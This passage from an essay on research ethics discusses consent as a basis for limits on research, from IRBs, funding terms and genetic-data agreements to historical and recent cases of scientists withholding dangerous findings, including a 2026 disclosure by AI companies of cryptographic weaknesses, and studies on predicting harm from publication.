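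The American Association of University Professors, which usually defends academic freedom, disagreed in a 2001 report that Hamburger quotes. The association argued that scholars have no right to federal money, so the government may ask for assurances that they will protect their subjects. The government already reviews proposals for scientific value before funding them, and nobody complains. Hamburger replies that reviewing proposals for funding is very different from setting up permission boards for research across the country.

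Hamburger's reply is convincing for research that the government does not fund. A professor who applies for a federal grant can be said to accept its terms, but a student doing unfunded interviews has accepted only the university's rules. For such cases, the association answered that researchers have a professional duty not to harm their subjects, whoever funds the work. They do, but as Hamburger points out, that duty doesn't establish that a board should enforce it by requiring approval in advance.

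His argument is weaker for studies that could injure someone. In those studies, the board is supposed to protect another person's consent, and a researcher's freedom has never included a right to experiment on people who have not agreed. The case for review is weakest when the researcher is the only person at risk. Crable and colleagues describe Evan Morris, a Yale radiology professor who proposed an experiment on himself. His ethics board questioned whether he could obtain consent from himself.

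#### When one funder dominates

Whether a condition is a fair bargain depends on what happens to someone who refuses it. A historian who dislikes one foundation's terms can try another or write the book without a grant, but a biologist who needs a high-security laboratory has neither option. Many biologists in the United States depend on NIH, whose *Policy & Compliance* describes the agency as the largest public funder of biomedical research in the world. The 2026 ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research leaves privately funded work legal, but that is little help to a laboratory with no private funder.

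Crable and colleagues write that restricting funding for particular topics "is not censorship per se", though they find it worrying when the reasons are political. Their examples include the Trump administration's efforts to restrict research on climate change and gender identity and to limit funding for some vaccines. The distinction is sensible up to a point, because no government can pay for everything and scientists who lose funding are still free to speak.

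But it fits badly with the rest of their account. They define censorship as including the suppression of research into certain questions because the knowledge would be undesirable or contrary to someone's political values, and they list funding as one place where academics censor one another. On that definition, the reason for refusing a grant matters more than who refuses it. If a panel of professors censors a topic by refusing grants for political reasons, so does a minister who does the same, and probably more effectively.

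Consent does not help much when a funder simply refuses money, because nobody has been asked to agree to anything. It matters more when a funder attaches terms to a grant, though the scope of those terms is also important. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court held that the government could decide what its own programme paid for but could not use the money to control what recipients said outside it. On the same principle, an agency could fairly ask a virologist to get its approval for papers from the project it funds, but not for everything she writes. Consent also depends on when the terms are disclosed. A scientist who learns of a publication limit three years into a project, when two students' doctorates depend on the work, cannot realistically leave.

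Funders can also use their power to force publication. On 3 December 2026 the NIH announced that it would soon propose that all researchers it funds share their results on preprint servers, which post papers online, usually before peer review. That should help readers, who have no say when an author holds something back. But unless the policy includes exceptions, it could give researchers less freedom to delay results they think are dangerous.

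### Participants' consent to the use of their data

The people who supply blood, answers or brain scans can also set limits on research, usually before anyone knows what it will find. In 1990 researchers at Arizona State University began collecting blood from the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. Members understood that the project was about diabetes, but the consent form referred more broadly to the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples from Asia.

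Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of this in 2003 when she attended a student's presentation at the university. The migration work contradicted the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon, and the work on inbreeding and schizophrenia carried a stigma. Members sued. In 2010 the university settled, agreeing to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return the remaining blood, so no court decided whether the consent form had been broad enough to cover these studies.

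On the consent-based view, stopping the migration study would not have been censorship, even if its findings were sound, because the researchers had no right to use the blood for it without the donors' consent. A defender of openness might reply that the samples already existed and the study did the donors no harm. But the donors lost their say in the matter, and people who discover that their blood was used without consent are less likely to give it again.

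#### Can a group refuse when its members agree?

The Havasupai case is mainly about individuals who had not agreed to what researchers did with their blood. A case is harder if every donor agrees to a study of the tribe's origins but the tribal council objects. The council's objection has merit, because a finding about a small tribe affects members who gave no blood. Donors' relatives cannot keep the genes they share with donors private, and any stigma would fall on the whole tribe. Some tribes have acted on this reasoning, including the Navajo Nation, which placed a moratorium on genetic research within its territory in 2002.

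A group veto also has drawbacks. A council could stop a member from joining a study that might help to treat her own illness. Most groups have nobody who could give or refuse consent. The Navajo have an elected government, but women and Black Americans do not, and many of them would disagree with an advocacy group that claimed to decide for them. Police officers and landlords are groups too, and few people would let them veto research into how they treat the public.

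It seems reasonable for a tribe with its own government to set terms for researchers who come onto its land or recruit through its clinics. Those terms give the tribe some control over access, but not a right to suppress every finding about its members. Critics of research on group differences therefore have a weak case if they appeal only to the group's consent, and have to show that the research does harm.

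#### How limits on genetic data work

Large genetic databases need a way to pass participants' wishes on to researchers who will never meet them. Under the NIH system described in the Federal Register (2026), the institution that collected the data certifies that they are suitable for sharing, and an agency committee then reviews each request to use them. The researcher and their university also accept a data-use agreement. In the Philadelphia study of children's development, that agreement limited researchers to the project they had described, barred them from sharing the data with anyone not named in the request, and required them to report what they published.

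The participant signs only the first document in this chain, so her consent protects her only if others keep the promises made later. McIntire found at least 63 cases since 2007 in which someone improperly released NIH genomic data, used them for unapproved purposes or left them open to theft. The NIH approved more than 92,000 access requests over the same period, so known breaches are rare. But the NIH relies heavily on researchers' good faith, and a federal watchdog has warned that it may be missing violations.

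#### The dispute over Bryan Pesta

The best-documented breach led to the 2019 ancestry paper. Pesta, its lead academic, lost his tenured post at Cleveland State University in 2022 and sued, claiming that the university had punished him for his conclusions. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in November 2025. White's (2025) opinion in *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* describes what he had asked to do with the Philadelphia data.

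Pesta made three requests in 2018. The first was about sex differences. In the second, he asked to study whether ancestry predicts mental health. In the third, he asked to test how well polygenic scores for educational attainment and schizophrenia worked across ethnic groups. These scores add up many small genetic effects to predict a trait. In the third request, Pesta mentioned intelligence and proposed separate analyses of white and African American samples, but he did not propose to explain the gap between them.

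The NIH found that Pesta had gone beyond his second request in a related paper, uploaded data to an unapproved server in the Netherlands, and failed to report the 2019 paper when he renewed his access. It later added violations by a collaborator who apparently held the data and refused to destroy them. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Pesta's lawyer, Kelly (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the third request had cleared Pesta to study racial differences in intelligence, that other researchers had used the same Dutch server, and that both the NIH and the university had kept renewing his access after the complaints began.

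A broken data agreement can be a pretext for punishing an unpopular conclusion, and Pesta had some evidence of hostility. One member of the university's investigating committee wanted its report to condemn his subject as unethical. The court found that the committee left out much of that language, and that the university would have dismissed him for the violations whatever his paper had concluded. It also noted that Pesta had described the research openly when he asked for a sabbatical, and that the university approved it without objection.

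That is fairly good evidence that the university was not trying to suppress the topic from the start, but it dates from before the paper caused a scandal. A comparison with other offenders would be more revealing, but Pesta offered no evidence that the university had treated similar professors more leniently. His three-year suspension from using NIH data was reportedly the most severe the agency had ever imposed, which could reflect either the number of his violations or the attention his conclusions attracted.

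The trial judge had gone further and suggested that the university could probably have fired Pesta for the paper itself, because public employees have little constitutional protection for what they write as part of their jobs. The appeals court did not rule on that point. If the judge was right, professors' contracts would restrict what they write far more than most of them think they have agreed to.

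#### What happened to the families' consent

Pesta also obtained data from a second child study, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which enrolled more than 11,000 children. The project's scientists say in *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth* that Pesta misled the NIH to get the data, then shared them with an unauthorised person who posted race research based on them. They dispute that the project failed to keep the data safe, since nobody released names or other identifying details.

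That answers a complaint about privacy, but the families objected to how the data were used, which can breach the terms of their consent even if no one is identified. Several told McIntire that they would never have taken part had they known that anyone could use the data to promote racial division. *It’s Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, similarly describes the misuse as a violation of a basic expectation that families bring to research.

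The organisers' decision not to tell the families made this worse. People can withdraw from a study only if they know what is happening to their data. Parents had also agreed on behalf of children who are now adults and might have wanted to decide for themselves. After the story broke, the project wrote to participants. ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* acknowledges that some were dismayed that they had not heard earlier.

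Jerrard (2026) takes the opposite view in *The Activist Veto*, written for the National Association of Scholars, a conservative-leaning American group. Jerrard portrays the reaction as an activist outcry to censor data. That would be a fair description of a demand that nobody ever study group differences, but not of a demand that researchers keep the promises they made to get these data.

Still, participants' consent cannot justify every limit. A donor can reasonably agree to research on diabetes and nothing else. But if donors could allow research on intelligence only when the result was flattering, readers could not trust the published record, because they would never see the other results. Donors should therefore be able to limit topics and uses, but not conclusions. The NIH's policy of discouraging "stigmatizing research" comes close to limiting conclusions, because whether a study is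 stigmatising may depend on what it finds.

The NIH can also change its policy after people have handed over their data. McIntire reports that early in the second Trump administration, it removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from the description of stigmatising research in its guidelines for one large genetic database. Participants who had relied on the earlier wording had no say in the change.

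Security rules have become stricter. In December 2025 the NIH proposed a policy that would define which human data researchers must share only through controlled access and set common security standards for the repositories that hold them, according to COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*. *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), from Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, sets out expectations for giving approved users access to genomic data.

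Much of the burden of this protection falls on honest researchers. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) describes a neuroscientist in Louisville who was starting a project on the ABCD data when he found that the genetic information now fell under a federal protocol for highly sensitive material. Rules on secure computers make it harder to copy data at home, as Pesta's collaborator may have done, but they do much less to stop an approved researcher from lying about the purpose of a study.

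#### Retraction for lack of consent

Journals sometimes enforce participants' consent after publication. In 2024 *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers by researchers in China, some of them based on DNA from Uyghurs and Tibetans. The Belgian scientist Yves Moreau had questioned whether people could freely refuse to give samples when the police were involved in the research. The journal cited inconsistencies between the consent documents and the work reported.

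Clark and colleagues' definition would probably count such retractions as censorship, since the objection was not to the quality of the science. A simple consent-based view also counts them as censorship, because the authors did not agree to them. To avoid this result, a defender has to say that participants' consent comes first, and that an author has no right to publish results based on data she had no right to collect. That ranking is plausible, but it rests on a judgement about people's rights over their own bodies and data, which the idea of consent alone does not supply.

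The four kinds of consent fail in different ways, and in each case some of the harm falls on people who never agreed to it.

| Kind of consent | Who consents | Who bears the cost | What would make the consent defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's own restraint | The researcher | The researcher, co-authors, and readers who lose the result | Fear of punishment, or false information about the danger |
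| Contract or voluntary review | The employee or author, or sometimes the employer | The author, and members of the public who needed the information | Hidden or very broad terms, or an improper threat of compulsion |
| Condition of funding | The university and the researcher who takes the grant | Researchers with no other funder, their students, and readers | No real alternative, terms added midway, or terms that reach unfunded work |
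| Participants' limits on data | Participants, or parents on behalf of children | Researchers who cannot use the data, and people the research might have helped | Vague or misleading forms, pressure to take part, or later changes to the terms |

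## Whether withholding a finding keeps it from others

Withholding a dangerous finding protects people only until someone else discovers or publishes it. Even a short delay can be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to prepare. But if another laboratory is about to publish the same result, the team that withholds it gives up credit for it and gains almost nothing.

How long a secret lasts depends largely on how many groups could make the same discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group working on a problem has a 10 per cent chance of solving it in any year. With ten other groups, the chance that at least one has solved it passes 50 per cent after about eight months. With only two, that takes more than three years. Simultaneous discovery is common in science, as when two separate teams produced the H5N1 papers in the same year.

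### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every group that has a finding means well, one of them may wrongly decide to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who care only about the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for everyone.

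Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have overpaid, because everyone else valued the item less.

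The 65 per cent figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty risk assessment, they would make the same mistake, and the chance would fall back to 10 per cent. Real research groups are probably somewhere in between, since they read the same journals but have different temperaments and rivals.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. Schubert (2022) says a group can avoid the curse by deciding together, talking before acting, or having a norm of deferring to the other members. The table shows the effect of voting in the example, assuming that each group also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe finding dangerous.

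| Groups that must judge the finding safe before anyone publishes | Chance that a dangerous finding comes out | Chance that a safe finding stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of the 10 | 65% | Almost 0 |
| At least 2 | 26% | Almost 0 |
| At least 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All 10 | Almost 0 | 65% |

A majority vote does well on both counts, while a rule that requires everyone's agreement reverses the curse by letting the most fearful group decide. Few scientists could hold such a vote in practice, because the groups would have to know about one another, discuss the finding without leaking it, and accept the result.

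A group can also correct for the curse on its own. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse is not a problem for agents in general, because those who allow for their own fallibility will act more cautiously. A team that knows nine others have studied the same result and kept quiet should suspect that it has missed something. But a team that sees only silence can't tell whether others judged the result dangerous or never found it.

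Deference can also suppress useful results. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Many advances began with someone who ignored what most contemporaries thought. John Gilmore acted unilaterally when he posted the cryptography paper that Xerox had agreed to withhold, and no disaster followed.

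That record may be misleading, since people celebrate the mavericks who were right and forget many who were wrong. It also contains few findings that could have killed millions. The principle therefore seems better suited to a small class of dangerous and irreversible publications than to science in general, where one mistaken paper usually does little harm and someone can correct it.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

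Physicists tried twice to keep research on nuclear fission secret. The first attempt collapsed in about two months.

In January 1939 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, published evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction and a bomb might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was probably looking for the same neutrons, and raised the idea of not publishing such results. In March Szilard found the neutrons, as did Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University. Fermi disliked secrecy, but both teams held their papers back.

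Joliot-Curie refused. His team had already reported the neutrons in *Nature*, and in early April he replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. His team then published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus released. The estimate was too high, but it implied that a chain reaction could work. The Americans allowed their own papers to be published. By the end of April, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about uranium, and officials in Berlin had met to discuss it for the first time.

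One refusal was enough to end the agreement, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. But French silence probably wouldn't have gained much time. Hahn and Strassmann had already shown physicists everywhere where to look, and anyone with a well-equipped laboratory could count the neutrons.

The second attempt began in 1940, with Europe at war. That June, two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of element 93, a step on the way to plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee under the National Research Council, and American journal editors agreed to send it papers on uranium before printing them. The committee had no legal power and relied on scientists' goodwill. Authors kept credit for their work because a withheld paper could later appear with its original submission date. In one such paper, submitted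 in May 1940 and published in 1946, Louis Turner of Princeton argued that ordinary uranium could absorb neutrons and become a new material capable of fission.

American physicists kept to this arrangement until the government's bomb project took over the secrecy in 1942. The clearest benefit of secrecy may have come from a measurement that Szilard had already persuaded Fermi not to publish, which showed that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because some German scientists suspected the impurities and the army may have rejected purer graphite as too expensive.

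Withholding research on fission also helped reveal that a bomb was being developed. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh to see who had responded to the discovery. Nobody had, and the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The government authorised one that September. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the Allied work, so the letter may not have been decisive, but Flerov had correctly inferred the existence of secret work from the journals alone.

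In Bostrom's terms, the silence was a signalling hazard. It stood out because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and every well-known physicist in the field stopped publishing on it at about the same time.

### The Progressive's hydrogen-bomb article, 1979

Forty years after scientists restrained themselves in the fission case, the US government tried to impose secrecy on an unwilling author. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had pieced together the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, factory tours and interviews. He wanted to show that official secrecy protected very little and kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print his article.

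The government sued, arguing that under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped build the first atomic bombs, supported the government's case. In March 1979 a federal judge barred publication, reasoning that a delay would harm the magazine far less than wrongly allowing publication could harm the world.

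The order held for six months. During that time, everyone who followed the case could infer that Morland's article was substantially right, since the government would probably not have sued over a wrong one. A researcher found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, where officials had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had taken up the subject, described much of the design in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed the letter in September. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

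The ban therefore delayed the article briefly and gave it a great deal of publicity. The article probably did little damage, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and a country that lacks the uranium or plutonium for one cannot use the design. But the episode is weak evidence about secrets in general, because Morland worked from material that was already public. A finding that exists only in one laboratory's notebooks would be much easier to protect.

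### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974 to 1976

Paul Berg's decision to postpone his tumour-virus experiment led to a much wider agreement. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until scientists had assessed the risks. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

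About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Some wanted no further limits. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now thought the pause should end, and Joshua Lederberg feared that any guidelines would become law. The majority agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed riskier. Many experiments would require bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which other scientists then had to develop. The NIH issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

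As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause. It was short and affected only some experiments in a new field. A scientist would also have gained little by breaking it, since scientists earn credit by publishing and a paper would have revealed the breach. Most of the feared dangers never appeared, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years.

But Asilomar is not strong evidence that scientists can keep a finding from an enemy. The scientists there were worried about accidents, so they paused experiments but left the existing techniques in print. Their agreement also didn't stop the secret Soviet weapons programme from later using genetic engineering, even though Soviet scientists had attended the meeting.

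### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Life uses only one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that it could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that limit bacteria recognise them the same way. A mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals and crops.

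The group opposed building mirror bacteria, or funding the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Some members gave up their own plans, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who stopped working towards a mirror cell. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community then took up the question. In 2025, researchers met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to set the limit. The US government has since banned federal funding for making mirror organisms.

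*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that "pretty much everyone" agrees with the title's verdict. But Ireland adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think. One reason is that much of the research leading to a mirror cell is useful in itself. Mirror-image molecules could make better medicines, partly because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down.

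*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who are pushing to ban mirror-life research or at least restrict it heavily. Others think a broad ban is premature. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image proteins, has argued that a living mirror cell is still a long way off and that stopping work on the molecules would sacrifice real benefits. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine cells use to make proteins. It would let chemists produce mirror-image drugs far more easily, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

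The 2024 group published its reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages, although the warning could create an attention hazard. Publishing seems defensible, because a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would take many advances by well-funded laboratories. Some of those laboratories were already moving towards it without having considered the danger, and they would not have stopped if the group had stayed silent. The agreement has held so far, but nobody has yet had the ability to break it.

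### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The newest case began in the summer of 2026, when at least three AI companies told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to an Axios article that interstice (2026) copied to LessWrong under the title *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. This stayed secret for months. The government asked the companies to pause the work. Reuters reported, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Anthropic had held off such work since October, that Google's had stopped in November, and that OpenAI had also paused.

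The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other government offices also disclosed in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but judged that these posed no immediate and widespread threat.

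On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

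Anthropic had been much more open when less was at stake. In July it published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November it released work on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Goldwasser (2026) judged that the attack in that work would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

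#### What an announcement without details gives away

The statement revealed that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them. A foreign laboratory that had doubted whether code-breaking was worth the computing time now has reason to try. The laboratory also learned that two companies had succeeded separately, which suggests that a third could. Withholding the dates makes it harder to estimate how capable a model has to be to find the weaknesses.

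The government's advice revealed more, because people cannot replace a weak algorithm unless they know which one it is. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, drew his conclusions in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* on the day the guidance appeared. The NSA had told operators to look for several methods, including all but two elliptic curves. Elliptic curves underlie much of the encryption on the web, and P-256, one of the most common, was not one of the two exceptions. The agency still accepted RSA, an older method, as a temporary measure. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Since the government mentioned no progress in building quantum computers, he also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

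This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. The NSA was listing methods that its own standards did not approve, so P-256 might have been on the list without any new discovery. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several other clues, which conflict. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. They may call a method broken when an attack beats its design strength, even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

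An attacker with good mathematicians could therefore narrow the search within hours, while most ordinary users could not tell whether they were in danger. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes rumours that spread in the absence of information, including fears that banks had only days or weeks. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official saying that people did not need to hoard food. Soghoian worries more that frightened organisations will cause failures by replacing their systems in a hurry.

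The experts who might have calmed people largely stayed quiet. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they broke that promise. He also asks whether the NSA had found the weaknesses first. If it had, other intelligence agencies may have found them too, and withholding the finding would give no protection against those agencies.

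#### How long the secret needs to last

As of 7 December, secrecy had kept the most useful part of the finding, the withheld methods, from becoming public. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. Many other organisations will take longer, so the methods would need to stay secret well into 2027 to protect most users.

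Withholding a finding may not keep it from others. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the work that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Another of the news agency's sources noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A rival 90 days behind would not necessarily find the same weaknesses in that time, because it would have to look in the right place and pay for the computing, but the announcement made it more likely to do both. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work, which would require no mathematical insight.

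Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, supports caution in disclosing a discovery when defenders need time to respond, but she opposes slowing down discovery itself. She argues that adversaries would go on making similar discoveries, and that people can trust a cryptographic method only after experts have tried hard to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement. Her distinction is a good one here because keeping an attack secret for six months gives defenders a head start, whereas a pause in research leaves them ignorant of the next weakness while others keep looking. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

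### Where restraint held

The two agreements that clearly held were the American review of uranium papers and the recombinant DNA pause. In both cases, relatively few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders mostly knew one another and could expect to hear about a breach. Szilard's first appeal failed even though few laboratories were involved, because Joliot-Curie had no particular reason to trust that everyone else would wait.

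Both agreements were also easier to accept because the wait was limited and had a purpose. The DNA pause lasted less than a year before the Asilomar meeting relaxed it, and physicists ran their voluntary system for about two years before the state took over. In the meantime, biologists developed weakened bacteria and safety rules, while the Allies worked on their own bomb, which they saw as protection against a German one.

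Few laboratories work on mirror life, and they trust each other a good deal, but their agreement not to build a mirror bacterium has no end date. Nobody has a defence that would make one safe to release, so the agreement may have to last as long as anyone could build one, including scientists who were not at the meetings. As the technology improves, more groups will be able to break the agreement.

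Keeping the cryptographic weaknesses secret has a purpose and a rough end date, since the new standards already exist and organisations are adopting them. But the groups that could rediscover the weaknesses include commercial rivals and hostile states, which have no agreement with one another. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and replacing the algorithm will not protect messages copied before the change.

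## Whether harm can be predicted before publication

Withholding a finding has drawbacks even if it stays secret, and is justified only if publication would have done harm. Someone has to judge that in advance. Psychologists can test within a few weeks how readers react to a paper on race or sex, but nobody can run an experiment to see how often a laboratory virus starts a pandemic, or who might turn a published method into a weapon.

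### How people expect others to react

*Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* is the most direct test of forecasts about group harm. Clark, Graso and colleagues (2023) ran two studies with 1,865 American adults in representative samples and preregistered both, recording their predictions beforehand.

In the first study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings*, 983 people read excerpts from five real papers. Clark, Graso and colleagues expected liberals to dislike the findings that women gain more from male mentors than from female ones and that there is no evidence of racial discrimination in police shootings. They expected conservatives to be surprised by the findings that bringing Christian concepts to mind increases racial prejudice and that children with same-sex parents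 are no worse off than other children. The fifth finding, meant to be more neutral, was that child sexual abuse does not cause severe and lasting psychological harm to every victim. A sixth excerpt, from an invented study, described either liberals or conservatives as less tolerant.

After each excerpt, a third of the participants said which of ten actions they would support. For the mentoring paper, these included discouraging young women from approaching female mentors, paying for more research, and investing in mentoring programmes. The other participants guessed what percentage of American adults would support each action. The error in their guesses was the difference from the percentage of the first group who supported each action.

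The second study, with 882 people and three findings, added financial incentives. The researchers promised to donate $100 to each initiative that a majority of the first group supported, and gave $100 gift cards to the five people whose guesses were most accurate.

In both studies, participants overestimated support for harmful actions and underestimated support for helpful ones. The average overestimate of harm was medium to large, which in psychology usually means between 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations. Paying participants for accuracy made little difference. They knew that helpful actions would be more popular than harmful ones, but underestimated the gap. Participants who overestimated harm more were also more likely to support censoring the research.

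That last result is a correlation. Fear of harm may lead people to favour censorship, but people who already want a paper suppressed may also overstate the harm. The main result has another possible explanation too. People tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones, whatever the subject. If 10 per cent of people support a harmful action and 80 per cent support a helpful one, guesses of 25 and 65 per cent would look like pessimism about science but might only reflect reluctance to guess extreme numbers.

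The "actual" reactions were also only what people were willing to state. Few respondents will admit that they want to keep a group out of leadership posts, so the guessers may have been more accurate than they seemed. The donations only partly fix this, because one person's answer hardly affects what a majority supports, so respondents can look generous without giving anything up. A low average can also hide a dangerous minority. If 5 per cent of American adults supported a harmful action, that would be about 13 million people, far more than a campaign of harassment needs.

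Reactions to an excerpt also don't show what happens to policy or prejudice over years, which is what Kitcher's political asymmetry is about. His central example, a finding that a race is innately less intelligent, was not among the six findings. The guessers were members of the public, whereas an editor has usually read many disputed papers and seen what followed. Clark told the Association for Psychological Science that she wanted to find out whether editors and reviewers make the same mistake. No independent team appears to have published a replication, and *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, a later paper that Clark also worked on, says that the overestimation of harm "needs further exploration".

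### Experiments that did find harm

Other researchers have measured attitudes directly, and some found the kind of effect that Kitcher feared. In the first study in *Scientific supremacy*, Nam and Sawyer (2023) gave news articles to 146 students. Those who read that a single gene might cause obesity, and that it was more common in African Americans, later expressed more racial prejudice and less support for universal health care than those who had read about summer homework. A more careful version of the article, which mentioned diet, exercise and the need for more research, also seemed to raise prejudice, though the evidence was weaker.

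Their second study was larger and better designed. Nam and Sawyer measured overt racism in 1,276 participants about two weeks before they read the article and again just after. This time the article was about a "warrior gene" linked to violence. Some versions presented the gene as a simple cause and others as one influence among many, and only some gave different rates for Black and white Americans. Only people who read the simple version with racial figures showed a clear rise in racism compared with those who read about violence without any genetics.

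The effect was small. Together, the differences between the articles explained 0.6 per cent of the variation in how much people's attitudes changed. The estimates were also too uncertain to show that careful wording would have prevented the effect. But one short article about violence produced a measurable change in the direction Kitcher predicted, and people may read many such articles. Nam and Sawyer did not test people again, though, so the change may have faded within days.

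Schoolbooks may have similar effects. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* cites a study of 135 American pupils in which biology texts that emphasised race changed how the pupils saw different groups' abilities, including intelligence.

Research meant to help a disadvantaged group can also backfire. Hetey and Eberhardt (2014), in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration Increase Acceptance of Punitive Policies*, showed some people a "more Black" prison population and others a "less Black" one. The first group worried more about crime and was more willing to accept harsh policies. Marginal Revolution's *When should rhetoric be racially salient?* (2022) quotes a similar result from a study of 1,505 people by Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues. Reading about the inequalities behind racial disparities in COVID-19 made people less afraid of the disease, less sympathetic to those at risk and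 less supportive of precautions.

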